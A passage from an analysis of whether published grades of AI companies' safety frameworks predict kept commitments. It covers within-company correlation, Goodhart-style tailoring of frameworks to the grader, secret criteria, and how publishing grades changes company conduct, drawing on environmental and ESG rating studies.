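Suppose the study uses each company's overall grade to predict what happens to its commitments, and the outcomes for any two commitments from the same company have a correlation of 0.2. With ten commitments per company, the number of independent cases they are worth is

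120 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) = 43.

More commitments from the same twelve companies would raise this figure, but never above 12/0.2 = 60. Reaching 85 would take about 24 companies with ten commitments each, twice as many companies as METR counted with a published framework.

In a hypothetical result, the six companies with the highest grades keep 75% of their 60 commitments in force, and the other six keep 55% of their 60. An analyst who treated the commitments as independent would report a difference of 20 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 37. Allowing for correlation within companies widens the interval to between −8 and 48, so the grades might have no predictive value.

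Much of this problem can be avoided by comparing commitments within each company, to see whether the five that graders rated highest in each framework lasted longer than the five they rated lowest. Influences that affect the whole company would then cancel out, and the same 20-point difference would have an interval from about 5 to 35. This comparison could show that graders can tell which of Google DeepMind's commitments are more reliable, but it could not show whether Google DeepMind is safer than Meta.

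### Writing to the grading tool

Once a grade matters, companies have a reason to write their frameworks for the grader. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable when people make it a target. Daines and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that managers changed their practices to raise their governance ratings. SaferAI makes writing for the grader easy, because Stelling and colleagues published suggested improvements for all 780 combinations of company and criterion. A company could use a language model to turn them into a new framework in an afternoon. Stelling and colleagues warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

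Editing a framework to gain points can be useful. If a company promises quarterly tests to raise its grade and then runs them, the grading tool has worked. Grades lose predictive value when companies add words without adding practices. Suppose the correlation between grades and protection is 0.5, and companies then make edits that are unrelated to protection but double the variance of the grades. The correlation falls to 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. If every company instead copies the same suggestions, the scores bunch together near the top, and grader error again accounts for most of the remaining differences.

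To detect companies that tailor their frameworks to the grading criteria, graders could keep some criteria secret until each round is over. A company that has really improved should gain on the secret criteria as well as the published ones. One that gains 20 points on the published criteria and 2 on the secret ones has probably tailored its framework. Secrecy also prevents companies from working on weaknesses they haven't been told about, so graders should publish the secret criteria after each round and write new ones for the next.

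### Grades that change conduct

Alaga and colleagues hope that grades will "promote a race to the top". If companies respond to poor grades by improving, the grades may stop predicting outcomes. In an invented example, companies would keep 80% of their highly graded commitments and 50% of their poorly graded ones if nobody published the grades. Publication embarrasses them into preventing half of the expected failures in the second group, so they keep 75% of those commitments. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 5, and researchers would find that the grades predicted almost nothing, even though publishing them had prevented many failures.

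Environmental ratings seem to have had this effect. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, studied several hundred companies, using a rating agency's expansion to companies it had not rated before. Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to a summary in the Chicago Booth Review (2015). An earlier version, *Shamed and Able* (2007), found the largest improvements among poorly rated companies that could improve cheaply. By that logic, a poor grade would be more likely to lead AI companies to adopt a testing schedule than to promise to halt development.

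Good ratings can also lead companies to behave worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes companies that reduced their charitable giving after a rating named them as generous. The researchers suggest that many of these companies expected investors to punish them for spending too much on philanthropy. An AI company with the top grade for safety might similarly face pressure to justify spending more on safety than its rivals. If companies with low grades improved, or those with high grades became less careful, the grades would look less accurate than they were when they were given.

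How strongly AI companies respond to outside criticism is uncertain. The missing responses that the Belfer Center counted suggest that many findings lead to no visible change. If so, publication would distort the study less. But the count covers specific findings about models, and a company may care more about a letter grade in the news.

The organizers could measure the effect of publication by publishing only half of the grades at first. They would choose that half at random within each company, give the rest to a trusted third party, and publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file so that anyone could later confirm that nobody had changed it. The sealed grades would show how well graders predict events when companies can't react, and the difference between the halves would show how much publication changes conduct. The halves would not be fully independent, since a company embarrassed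 by one grade might review its whole framework. If a grader found a gap that could lead to deaths, the organizers would have to tell the company at once and drop that commitment from the comparison.
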